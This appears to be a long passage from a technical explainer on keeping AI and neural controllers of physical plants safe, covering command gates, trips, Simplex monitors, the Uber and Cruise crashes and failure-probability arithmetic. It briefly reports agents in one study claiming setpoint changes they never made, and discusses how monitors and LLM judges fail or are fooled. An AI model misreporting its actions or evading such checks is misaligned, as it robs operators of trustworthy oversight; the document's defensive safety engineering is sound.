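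*OperAItor* includes a test in which the drum that collects condensed liquid below the condenser leaks. The unchecked GPT-5 nano responded by lowering the drum's level target. This command was valid and within range, but it made the level controller draw off more liquid, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without any agent. With the digital twin predicting the effects of its commands, the agent instead reduced the feed and the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

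Simulation takes longer than checking against rules. With GPT-5 nano making one decision per fault, decisions averaged 28 seconds with the rules and 118 seconds with the digital twin. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends matching the check to the action. Rules suit discrete choices, such as which valve to open, and are fast enough to allow many attempts. Simulation suits changes to continuous targets, where a permitted value may be physically unreachable, but it leaves time for only a few attempts. When the attempts run out, control should pass to an engineered fallback.

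The language-model judge had the weakest record. Runs with the judge had more stops than runs with no check in two of the five comparisons, the same number in two and fewer in one. With GPT-5 nano acting repeatedly, the judge passed some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. The judge was the same model as the agent, so a misunderstanding that produced a bad proposal could also lead the judge to approve it. This is a more likely explanation than missing information alone, because the judge received the plant's state, which the models lacked when they did worst in Taukoor and colleagues' test.

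Giving the models more information about the plant did not reliably help either. In a follow-up on six failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes kept proposing to pump more liquid from the drum back into the column while the drum was already draining. A different or stronger model might make a better judge, but *OperAItor* did not test one. On the present evidence, a language-model judge may be useful as an extra source of objections, but it should not be able to approve a command that the rules or the simulation reject.

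### What a matched model leaves untested

In both simulated studies, the gate predicted the plant's behavior using an exact copy of the simulated plant. Rosenthal's gate therefore has a detection rate of 100 percent, which he warns against treating as an achievement. The same simulation produced both the gate's verdicts and the correct answers, so the rate shows only that the logs are consistent.

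The copy in *OperAItor* also included every active fault. A real digital twin would have to rely on a diagnosis to identify them, and the study's rule-based diagnosis ranked a genuine fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. If the condenser lost 80 percent of its cooling and the diagnosis identified a different cause, the twin would predict up to five times as much cooling as the plant could deliver, and could approve actions that depend on it.

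The tests also left out measurement error, since both gates started their simulations from the plant's true state. Many of Rosenthal's 534 purity verdicts depended on differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point or less, which could well be smaller than the error of a purity analyser on a real column.

*OperAItor* also stopped the plant's clock while the agent and the check were working. With Mistral and the digital twin, the average decision took 405 seconds. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops after about 414 seconds, so even a short delay in noticing the fault would make the average decision too late. On the same plant, GPT-5 nano's 118 seconds would leave almost five minutes to detect the fault and recover.

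Joo and Kim's runs used real sensors in real time, but the tasks were small adjustments to a slow plant without deliberate faults, and their software does not simulate the effect of a command. So none of the three studies tests a simulation-based check with an imperfect model during a fault. Vyas and Mercangöz plan such a test, and others could also start now because both simulators are public. They could give the gate's copy of the simulator a wrong valve capacity or a delayed reading and count how many more bad commands pass the gate.

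## Shutdown on fault and the choice of safe state

A command gate cannot protect the tank if the drive fails to respond to "0 L/s" or if a fault in the gate lets a bad command through. In either case, the level trip has to stop the pump by cutting its power. But a safe shutdown takes more than a power cut, and for some machines a power cut is the wrong response.

### A trip from detection to reset

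Suppose the outlet valve is shut, the gate has failed and the pump is running at 5 L/s when the level reaches 850 L. The level switch takes up to a second to detect this. Plants often set an alarm below the trip point so that an operator can correct the problem and avoid a costly shutdown. With the pump at full speed, an alarm at 810 L would come only 8 seconds before the trip, too late for most operators to respond. If a valve were leaking 0.1 L/s into the tank instead, the same alarm would give the operator almost seven minutes.

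The decision to trip is simple here because the contact is either open or closed. Plants with several sensors need a voting rule to make this decision.

The contactor then opens and cuts the pump's electricity, but other energy may remain. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* lists compressed air, hydraulic pressure and springs under tension as examples. If the tank's supply vessel stands higher than the tank, liquid could keep flowing through the stopped pump. The design would then also need a valve that springs shut when it loses power.

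The logic then confirms that the flow has stopped, ideally using a flow meter. If the contactor has welded shut and the meter still shows full flow 6 seconds after the level reached 850 L, the logic opens a second contactor. The pump stops within another 4.5 seconds, by which time the level is at most 902.5 L. Without the second contactor, the tank would overflow. Opening both contactors at the start avoids the extra delay.

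The trip then latches, so the pump stays off even after the level falls. Someone has to find the cause, which can be difficult because one trip sets off other alarms. When the pump loses power, the flow stops and the drive may report a fault, so the record must show which signal changed first. It should also include the last commands and the gate's verdicts, taken from the coupling's log. The controller's own report isn't enough, because some agents in Joo and Kim's tests reported setpoint changes they had never made.

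Finally, a person resets the trip once the cause has gone, and the pump must pass all the start-up checks before it can run again.

### A cause-and-effect table for the tank

Engineers often set out the required responses in a table with one row for each cause. The tank's could look like this:

| Cause | Ramp the speed to zero | Open the contactor | Sound an alarm | Latch until reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
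| Level reaches 850 L | No | At once | Yes | Yes |
| Inlet valve leaves its open position | No | At once | Yes | Yes |
| No flow 3 s after a speed command | No | At once | Yes | Yes |
| Stirrer stops | Over 10 s | After 10 s | Yes | Yes |
| Watchdog expires | Over 10 s | After 10 s | Yes | Yes |
| Controller requests a stop | Over 10 s | After 10 s | No | No |

If two causes occur together, the faster response applies. An engineer can also use the table as a test plan, creating each cause in turn and checking every effect in its row.

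The slow ramp after a watchdog trip protects the pipes and raises the final level only slightly. If the controller crashes just after sending "5 L/s" at 800 L, the pump delivers 17.5 L before the ramp begins and 25 L during it. The level stops at 842.5 L, 5 L higher than with an immediate power cut. If the drive fails to ramp down, the level trip cuts the power at 850 L.

### Three kinds of stop

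The table uses two of the three stop categories in NFPA 79, a US standard for industrial machines. According to Control Design, a category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop, then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power available.

A Category 0 stop suits equipment that is harmless without power, especially when the fault may be in the controls. According to a robot glossary on ManualsLib, it may be used when the robot exceeds a safety limit or when the safety part of its control system has a fault. But each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something nearby.

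In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, and the power goes off after one second or once the arm is still. This category fits machines that need power to stop quickly. A heavy saw blade may coast for a minute after a power cut, while a working drive could brake it in seconds. But the drive itself may be faulty, so a separate timer should cut the power after a fixed time, even if the machine has not slowed down.

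Category 2 suits short pauses and loads that a motor must hold up against gravity. In the tank, a "0 L/s" command produces a category 2 stop, because the pump stands still while the contactor stays closed. A drive fault or a new command could restart the pump, so category 2 is unsuitable when someone has to reach into the machine. For maintenance, workers disconnect the power and put a personal lock on the switch, which only the person who fitted it may remove.

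Category 2 is also a weak response to a faulty AI controller, because the equipment moves again as soon as the gate lets another command through. If power has to stay on, the coupling should block the controller's commands until someone has investigated.

### Who may reset a trip, and when

A reset needs its own limit, well away from the trip point. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. If the operator could reset the tank's trip at 849 L, the start-up check would still keep the pump off until the level fell below 800 L. From there, a faulty controller could trigger the next trip in about 10 seconds. If a reset required a level below 750 L, the next trip would take at least 20 seconds. The gap also prevents a noisy reading near the limit from making the trip ready for reset one moment and not the next. But the gap should not be too wide, since a reset limit of 300 L would keep the tank out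 of use until it had mostly drained.

The AI controller must not be able to reset its own trip, because whatever misled it may still be misleading it. If its level sensor is stuck at 650 L, the trip looks like a false alarm and a reset looks reasonable. Each reset also allows another demand on the trip. If the trip fails on one demand in 100, ten demands a day would mean an overflow about every ten days.

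The reset button should be wired directly to the trip circuit, with no network address the controller can write to, because a rule in the controller's prompt would not be enough to prevent it from resetting the trip. The controller can still collect the readings and suggest a cause, as long as a person checks the tank before pressing the button.

People can also reset a trip without thinking, so some machines require more than one action to reset. According to an Omron robot manual, the operator first releases the emergency switch, which restores power to the arm in a safe start-up mode. The operator then holds down another button for about three seconds before the robot returns to its previous mode.

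### When permission ends in the middle of a task

An operator may also withdraw the AI controller's permission to act when nothing is wrong, for example because a shift has ended or the controller's software needs an update. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or hazard, since a safe action can still be unauthorised. However, physical actions take time, and stopping one halfway can create new risks.

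Suppose a recipe needs 700 L and the operator withdraws permission at 650 L. Stopping the pump is safe for the tank but may spoil the batch. The coupling could stop at once, finish the current 20 L dose, or let a conventional controller fill the tank to 700 L. Someone has to choose between these exits in advance, because there is no time to discuss them while the pump is running. Whichever exit they choose has to work without the AI controller, which no longer has permission to act. (Software actions may also need undoing, which is a separate problem.)

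Plants may already have suitable exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the standards PackML (for packaging machines) and ISA-88 (for batch processes), and the positions that valves take when they lose power. He advises engineers to check that these exits cover every action the AI controller can start. They should also record how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the actuator. If the tank's gate checked the controller's permission only every 10 seconds, the pump could deliver another 50 L after the operator had withdrawn it.

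To test the exits, he recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the result with the approved plan. If a batch lasts five minutes and withdrawal is dangerous only during the 6 seconds when a valve is moving, each test has a 2 percent chance of hitting those seconds. Engineers would need about 150 tests for a 95 percent chance of hitting them at least once, so they should also aim some tests at moments they already suspect.

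### Machines that are not safe when they stop

Some systems have to keep working for a while after a fault:

| System | Danger after a plain power cut | Safer response | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multirotor drone | It falls | Hold position, then land | Motors, battery and flight control |
| Walking robot | It falls over | Settle on the ground, then cut power | Joints and balance control |
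| Car in traffic | It loses control or blocks a lane | Brake under control and stop somewhere clear | Brakes, steering and sensing |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel overheats | Stop the chain reaction and keep cooling | Pumps or natural circulation |

Designers have to choose a safe state for each actuator separately, because one plant can need opposite responses to a loss of power. In many nuclear reactor designs, electromagnets hold the control rods up, so a power failure drops them into the core and stops the chain reaction. The cooling pumps, however, need a backup supply, because just after shutdown the fuel still gives off about 6 or 7 percent of its full-power heat. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is around 200 megawatts. Chemical plants can make a similar distinction with springs that close the feed valve and open the cooling valve when power fails.

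The best response to a fault can also depend on the situation. Landing is usually safe for a drone, but not over a motorway. Stopping in its lane is usually safer for a car than driving on with faulty sensors, but not on a railway crossing. Designers can give the machine several fallbacks and rules for choosing between them, but applying those rules requires information about the surroundings, and the fault may have affected the sensors that provide it.

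### The Simplex architecture

When equipment has to keep running after a fault, something other than the AI controller has to run it. The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for this. Researchers proposed it in 1994 as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller (here, the AI controller) with a simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches between them.

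The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can do this. The AI controller may keep control only if its next command is certain to keep the system in R. For the tank, this rule gives the same 785 L limit at full flow as the shield. A more capable backup leaves the AI controller more freedom. For example, if the pipes could withstand an instant stop, the AI controller could keep full flow up to 795 L.

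*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for controllers built on large general-purpose models. It suggests rejecting or changing individual bad commands, and switching to the backup for more serious problems, such as high uncertainty or a broken assumption. The AI controller can then be highly capable without having unconditional authority over the machine. The paper is a research agenda, so evidence that this works must come from elsewhere.

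### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, released in September 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, tests Simplex with two neural controllers. In both systems, a hypervisor isolates the neural network from a protected compartment that contains the monitor, the backup controller and the motor commands.

The first system is a pole that stands upright at the end of a rotating arm and falls if the motor stops balancing it. Its state x consists of the angles and angular speeds of the pole and arm. The monitor calculates an "instability index", xᵀPx, where the matrix P weights the squares and pairwise products of these four quantities. The researchers chose P so that the backup should be able to recover from every state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns to the network only when the index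 falls below 0.1.

If the index depended only on the pole's angle and the backup could recover from 10 degrees, the index would be (angle/10)². The backup would take over at 10 degrees and hand back at about 3.2 degrees. This gap prevents rapid switching between the controllers, just as the tank's reset limit prevents rapid restarts.

In one test, the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push. The network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched to the backup, and the backup brought the pole back close to upright before the network resumed control. The measured times were short:

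| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Calculate the instability index | at most 0.0004 ms |
| Run the switching logic | at most 0.0031 ms |
| Get an answer from the neural network | 0.29 to 3.98 ms |
| Interval between monitor checks | 2 ms |
| Interval between motor commands | 4 ms |

Given these intervals, a hand-over should take effect within about 6 milliseconds. The network's slowest output in 10,000 samples came only 0.02 milliseconds before its deadline, so a missed deadline is quite possible in longer use. The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, so a late output triggers a hand-over instead of leaving the pole without control.

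The recovery guarantee has a gap because one bad command could in principle carry the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict the next state, but the researchers left the prediction out to save time. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable region is cautious, and they never saw this failure in their experiments. When they sampled the edge of the region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, they found no state from which the backup failed. They acknowledge that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

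The second system is a rover that drives down a corridor about 20 m long. Its protected compartment measures distances with laser light (lidar) and doesn't depend on the camera. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the backup limits its speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety stop began within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more but still reached the end of the corridor, because the backup limited its speed near the walls.

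The protection at the sides is less independent of the network. Because the corridor is only 2 m wide, the researchers made the side zones small to avoid needless stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network normally can't command more than 1 m/s, so the safety case relies on a property of the untrusted controller. The rover completed the attack run at up to 2 m/s, but that is limited evidence. The tests did not include a faulty lidar, and three of the seven researchers have financial ties to the company that sells the hypervisor.

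### What the monitor has to watch

A Simplex monitor protects only against the dangers it measures. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of its travel budget. A standard Simplex monitor, which checked for collisions and other driving hazards, detected none of these faults over 108 runs. The car completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Likewise, a monitor that checks only the tank's level would accept a batch with the wrong ingredients.

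Adding mission rules helped only when the monitor looked ahead. A version that checked whether the car had already broken a rule switched to the backup about 30 times per run, but the success rate stayed at 44 percent because the monitor often switched after the mission had become impossible. A version that predicted the effect of each command before the car carried it out raised the success rate to 73 percent with about five switches per run. The researchers designed this monitor for the kinds of fault they injected, so it would probably do worse against unexpected ones.

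### Uber in Tempe: a person as the backup

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph (71 km/h) | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
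| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 45 to 44 mph | Its classification changes repeatedly, and it does not brake for her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | It predicts that she will be in the car's path and starts a one-second suppression of emergency braking |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane, although she was walking across the road.

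Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, either the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator to take over, but the operator got no alert. Afterwards, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make an impact less severe.

Uber's software limited both the strength of braking and how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph, or to about 18 mph without the limit on build-up. The system lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the pedestrian and recognising the danger than it did to the suppression. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started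 controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, though this is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied.

The design relied on the operator as the backup controller, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last 6 seconds. Even an attentive person would have had almost no time to respond to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The Simplex rule requires the hand-over to come early enough for the backup to act, and a person needs far more time than a program.

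Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own collision-avoidance system, but it was designed to switch off during tests of Uber's system. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed their behavior. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and changed the software so that it would also brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

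### Cruise in San Francisco: harm after the first stop

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). The law firm Quinn Emanuel described these events in a report that Cruise commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

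The car pulled over because its software had misjudged the collision. Fortune (2024) reports that the software classified the crash as a side impact while the pedestrian was pinned between the car's wheels. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a technical investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the pedestrian was and had misjudged both its own position and which part of it had hit her. Cruise paid for this investigation too, and Koopman (2024) describes the public version as redacted.

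Pulling over can be a sensible response to a minor side collision because it gets the car out of traffic, but here the car chose that safe state using the same faulty picture of its surroundings that had made the crash dangerous. The first stop also wasn't latched, so the car moved again without anyone confirming that the road around and beneath it was clear. A car that has just hit something needs to treat an unknown condition as "not ready" before it moves, as a pump's start-up check does.

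The aftermath shows why a reset depends on an honest diagnosis. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those first meetings, staff relied on a video to show the dragging and didn't point it out. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly on the grounds that the company had not disclosed the second movement.

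Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated cars would remain stationary in similar cases. The update helps only if the software recognises such a case. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped after any contact it can't identify until a person has checked the scene. The car would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily, so the operator would need staff who can check quickly, especially if the car has stopped somewhere dangerous.

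## Faults that give no signal

A trip can respond only to a fault that changes some signal. Suppose the tank's contactor welds shut in March. The pump still starts and stops normally, because the drive brings the flow to zero before the contactor has to open. The level stays far below 850 L, so nobody discovers the fault until the drive fails in November and the trip cannot cut the power.

Normal operation can expose some of these faults. A feedback contact reveals a weld at the next routine stop, provided the control logic checks that the contactor opens as well as closes. But a stuck float in the trip's level switch stays hidden until a test or a real emergency, because the level doesn't normally reach it.

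### The average chance that a trip fails

Let λ be the rate at which a device develops hidden dangerous faults, and T the time between tests. If the last test left the device in working order, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand can come at any moment, so the figure that matters is the average over the whole interval:

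PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

PFD stands for "probability of failure on demand". *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from a Norwegian university, uses the example of a device with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test interval T of 8,760 hours, or one year. λT is 0.0175 and the PFD is half that, 0.0088, so the device fails on about one demand in 114. That is close to the one in 100 used earlier for the tank's trip. At this rate, the tank is without this protection for an average of 77 hours a year, without anyone knowing when.

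On average, the device passes about 56 yearly tests before one reveals that it has failed. In a plant with 25 such devices, testing reveals a failure roughly every second year. A short record of clean tests is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate. This device has an 84 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row, but a device that failed five times as often would still have a 42 percent chance.

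Testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the PFD to 0.0007. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, that λ stays constant and that demands occur at most about once a year. A controller that learns to rely on the trip would make demands too frequent for the formula to hold.

### Two channels and the causes they share

An obvious improvement is to add a second channel, with its own level switch and contactor, so that either channel can stop the pump. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. Squaring 0.0088 gives a figure that is slightly too low because both channels are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, shortly before the next test.

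Independence is the weak assumption. The same residue can coat both floats, or one technician can set both switches too high on the same afternoon. The usual correction assigns a fraction β of the failures to causes that disable both channels at once. With β at 5 percent:

| Way to lose both channels | Calculation | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Separate failures | (0.95 × 0.0175)² / 3 | 0.00009 |
| One shared cause | 0.05 × 0.0175 / 2 | 0.00044 |
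| Total | | 0.00053 |

The shared cause accounts for 83 percent of the total. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives a shortcut for two channels, 4/3 × PFD² + β × PFD, which produces almost the same answer, 0.00054. A third identical channel would nearly eliminate the separate failures but leave the shared ones, so the total would fall only to 0.00044. Halving β instead would cut the total to about 0.0003.

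Engineers can lower β by using two kinds of level sensor, mounting them in different places and having different people calibrate them. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used operating experience from the petroleum industry to draw up β values and checklists for particular equipment. If β is 10 percent, also a common assumption for sensors and valves, the PFD of the two channels rises to almost 0.001.

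IEC 61508 groups these results into safety integrity levels (SIL). A PFD between 0.001 and 0.01 corresponds to SIL 2, and one between 0.0001 and 0.001 to SIL 3. The second channel therefore moves the tank's trip up one level, based on PFD alone. The standard also has design and software requirements that must be met whatever the value of λ.

### Voting and false trips

When either of two channels can stop the pump, either can also stop it needlessly. A false trip interrupts production and adds risk, since many plants are at their most dangerous while shutting down and starting up. Designers balance missed trips against false ones by choosing how many channels must agree before the pump stops.

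For the comparison below, we assume that each channel also raises a false alarm once in ten years, that 5 percent of both kinds of failure are shared, and that someone repairs a channel within a day of a false alarm.

| Channels | The pump stops if | PFD | One false trip in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | it calls for a trip | 0.009 | 10 years |
| Two | either calls for a trip | 0.0005 | 5 years |
| Two | both call for a trip | 0.017 | about 200 years |
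| Three | at least two call for a trip | 0.0007 | about 200 years |

Requiring both of two channels to agree is the worst choice for safety, because one dead channel blocks the trip. Two out of three is popular because a single faulty channel can neither stop the plant nor disable the protection. The tank's figure of 0.0007 for this arrangement is a little optimistic. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), an industry group's workshop, multiplies β by 1.5 for two out of three, which raises the figure to 0.0009.

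### What a proof test finds

A proof test operates the protection to look for hidden faults. The best test of the tank's trip is to fill the tank to 850 L under supervision and check with the flow meter that the pump has stopped. Pressing a test button on the relay is quicker but would miss a stuck float. Lifting the float by hand would find that fault but miss a switch mounted at 950 L. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a Norwegian calculation method that includes a separate term for failures that no scheduled test reveals.

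A valve can fail in several ways, and a test may detect only some of them. In one of the 61508 Association's examples, technicians close a shutdown valve, time the movement and inspect the valve from outside. These checks detect 85 percent of the valve's failures. The other 15 percent are internal leaks, which only a leak test would detect.

Faults that the tests miss remain until someone restores the valve to new condition. If the tank's single channel had the same 85 percent coverage and engineers replaced it every ten years, its PFD would be

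0.85 × 0.0088 + 0.15 × 0.088 = 0.021

or more than twice the figure for a perfect test. The second term uses ten years as the interval, and it contributes more than the first although it covers far fewer faults.

The Association's main example has two valves, a safety computer with redundant modules, and three pressure sensors, two of which must agree. The first calculation gives a risk reduction of 777, meaning that the system fails on one demand in 777. Adjusting β lowers this to 717, and allowing for imperfect tests lowers it further to 295. The valves account for about 80 percent of the final PFD and the computer for less than 0.1 percent, so a better safety computer would barely reduce the PFD in that plant.

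Repairs can also leave a plant unprotected. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a pair of channels that takes a month to repair. If the plant keeps running with both channels disconnected, the repairs add 0.0015 to the PFD, which is 57 times the contribution from separate hidden failures. Disconnecting only the faulty channel reduces the addition to 0.00004. At the tank, keeping the pump off during the repair reduces it to zero.

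### Sensors that freeze or drift

The controller's inputs can also have hidden faults. If a tank's level float sticks at 650 L, its transmitter may still send a reading every second with a new timestamp and a correct checksum, so the watchdog and the age check both pass it. The reading is correct while the pump is off and the level is 650 L, so the fault starts to matter only when the tank fills.

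In an example from the 61508 Association, which uses failure data from a Norwegian reliability handbook, a pressure transmitter has 1.3 dangerous failures per million hours. The transmitter's own diagnostics detect 0.8 of these. The other 0.5 go undetected, which is about one hidden failure every 228 years for a single transmitter, or slightly more than four a year in a plant with 1,000 of them.

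The coupling can detect a frozen level reading by comparing it with the flow. If the outlet is shut and the pump delivers 4 L/s, the level should rise by 40 L in ten seconds, so a reading that doesn't move is wrong. Slow drift is harder to detect this way because the flow meter's own error accumulates. A meter that reads 1 percent low at an average of 2 L/s misses 72 L in an hour, far more than a drifting gauge's likely error. Detecting a bias of 10 L requires a second gauge, preferably of another type, or regular calibration.

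### Wrong arithmetic in AI chips

The controller can also calculate the wrong command from correct readings. Engineers use "silent data corruption" for a hardware fault that changes a result without causing an error message or a crash. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors in which a stray particle flips a bit. Many cases of silent data corruption come from defects in the silicon and may appear only with certain data, at certain temperatures or after months of wear.

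Most evidence on how often silent data corruption occurs comes from data centres that train large models. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites two older reports. Silent corruption caused 1.4 percent of unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on up to 16,000 GPUs. Google reported that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Both figures include only the corruption that somebody noticed.

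Tung and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, examined what corrupted results look like. They simulated a data-centre processor at the level of its logic gates, fixed one signal at 0 or 1, ran 63 small arithmetic programs and compared the output with a fault-free run. The 25,000 cases of silent corruption contained about 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
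| Another ordinary-looking number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.0% |

Software often checks for infinity and "not a number" (NaN) because they are obvious signs of trouble, but such a check would have missed 99 percent of these wrong values. How the check is written also matters. In most programming languages, comparisons such as "greater than 5" are false for NaN, so a gate that rejects any flow above 5 L/s lets NaN through, while one that admits only flows from 0 to 5 L/s blocks it.

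A zero may be harmless or dangerous, depending on which value it replaces. A zero in the final command stops the pump, but if the controller's internal estimate of the level becomes zero, the controller treats the tank as empty and commands full flow. Tung and colleagues attribute the zeros mainly to faults that cancel a calculation and leave the memory at its starting value. Setting that memory to an impossible value, such as −1, before each calculation should therefore expose many of these faults.

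The percentages apply only to chips that already have a permanent defect of this type, and don't show how common the defect is. They also count wrong values instead of incidents, so a single fault that blanks half the output weighs heavily. The test programs were simple sums and multiplications, and a full neural network might hide or amplify the errors.

Errors from particle strikes are much rarer. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, injected over 2 million faults for each of three neural networks on a small AI chip design. The strictest automotive safety level would allow the smallest version of the chip at most about one wrong answer in 10¹⁶. All four versions missed their targets, but at 0.3 milliseconds per answer, 10¹⁶ answers take about 95,000 years. An error rate a thousand times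 higher would still matter little for one pump, but a maker of a million cars could not ignore it.

A chip can do every calculation twice and compare the results. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an AI chip for satellites in orbit, where radiation is much stronger than on the ground. The second calculation runs slightly later than the first, so one disturbance is less likely to corrupt the same step in both. In simulated fault tests, this reduced faulty runs by 96 percent, but the chip did 48 percent less work in the same time. The chip can switch the duplication off for tasks such as sorting images and keep it on for steering.

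Meta can't duplicate the work of its whole fleet, so it tests the chips. One program tests every machine every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. Another runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. These are proof tests, so λT/2 applies to them. With a test every 60 days, a defect that the test can detect goes unnoticed for 30 days on average. The tests may never catch defects that depend on unusual data, just as tests in the valve example miss internal leaks.

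### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A neural network can be wrong even when its sensors and chip are working properly. A classifier usually converts its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the categories it knows. With two categories, a gap of 2 between the scores gives the higher-scoring category 88 percent, and a gap of 8 gives it 99.97 percent. The percentages only compare known categories, so an input that belongs to none of them can still receive a high percentage for one. In many common networks, the scores keep growing as the input moves away from the training data, so the stated confidence can rise too.

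A controller that sets a flow gives no confidence percentage with its output. If it was trained only on levels between 200 and 750 L, it will still output "3.2 L/s" at 790 L, in the same format as always. Engineers can record the range of each input during training and switch to the backup controller when an input falls outside its range. This check would catch the 790 L reading but miss a level that rises while the pump is off, because both readings are within their usual ranges and only the combination is new. Learned anomaly detectors are meant to detect such combinations, but whether protection should depend on them is a separate question.

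### Why a monitor with the same sensor cannot help

A Simplex monitor is designed to catch controller failures whatever their cause, but it receives no signal to intervene if it reads the same stuck gauge as the controller.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a limit on when a monitor can evaluate its switching condition. If up to q of its measurement channels may be arbitrarily wrong, a monitor that leaves the controller alone during normal operation can guarantee safety only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the plant's state.

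The tank example shows why the number is 2q and not q. Suppose the tank has two level gauges, one of which may be faulty, and they read 700 and 840 L. Either the level is 700 L and the second gauge is wrong, or it is 840 L and the first is wrong. The readings are the same in both cases, so no monitor can tell them apart. With a third gauge, the monitor can go by the majority. With one possible fault, it therefore needs three gauges, so that one is left after two are removed.

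If the monitor has only one gauge, and that gauge may be faulty, it has no other reading to compare it with. The same is true in the δ = 0 case of Wan and colleagues' bound for command gates.

When the readings conflict, the monitor can still act on the worst state that fits them. At the tank, that means stopping the pump because the level could be 840 L. This keeps the tank safe, but a faulty gauge can then stop production whenever it reads high. Al-Eryani compared monitors in a simulated mobile-phone network under attack. One that accepted the wrong explanation never switched to the backup, and the load reached 53 times its limit. One that assumed the worst switched in time, and the load peaked at 58 percent of the limit. An ordinary monitor, which used the best fit to all the readings, also switched in time, so an attack can fail even when the guarantee is lost.

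Al-Eryani also found two ways to relax the requirement. First, the monitor needs only the part of the state that determines whether the plant is safe, so a tank monitor can ignore the temperature if only overflow matters. Second, the monitor may have trusted channels, such as the tank's separate, hard-wired level switch, that are protected from whatever corrupts the others. In the simulated network, three trusted counters raised the number of corrupt channels that the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

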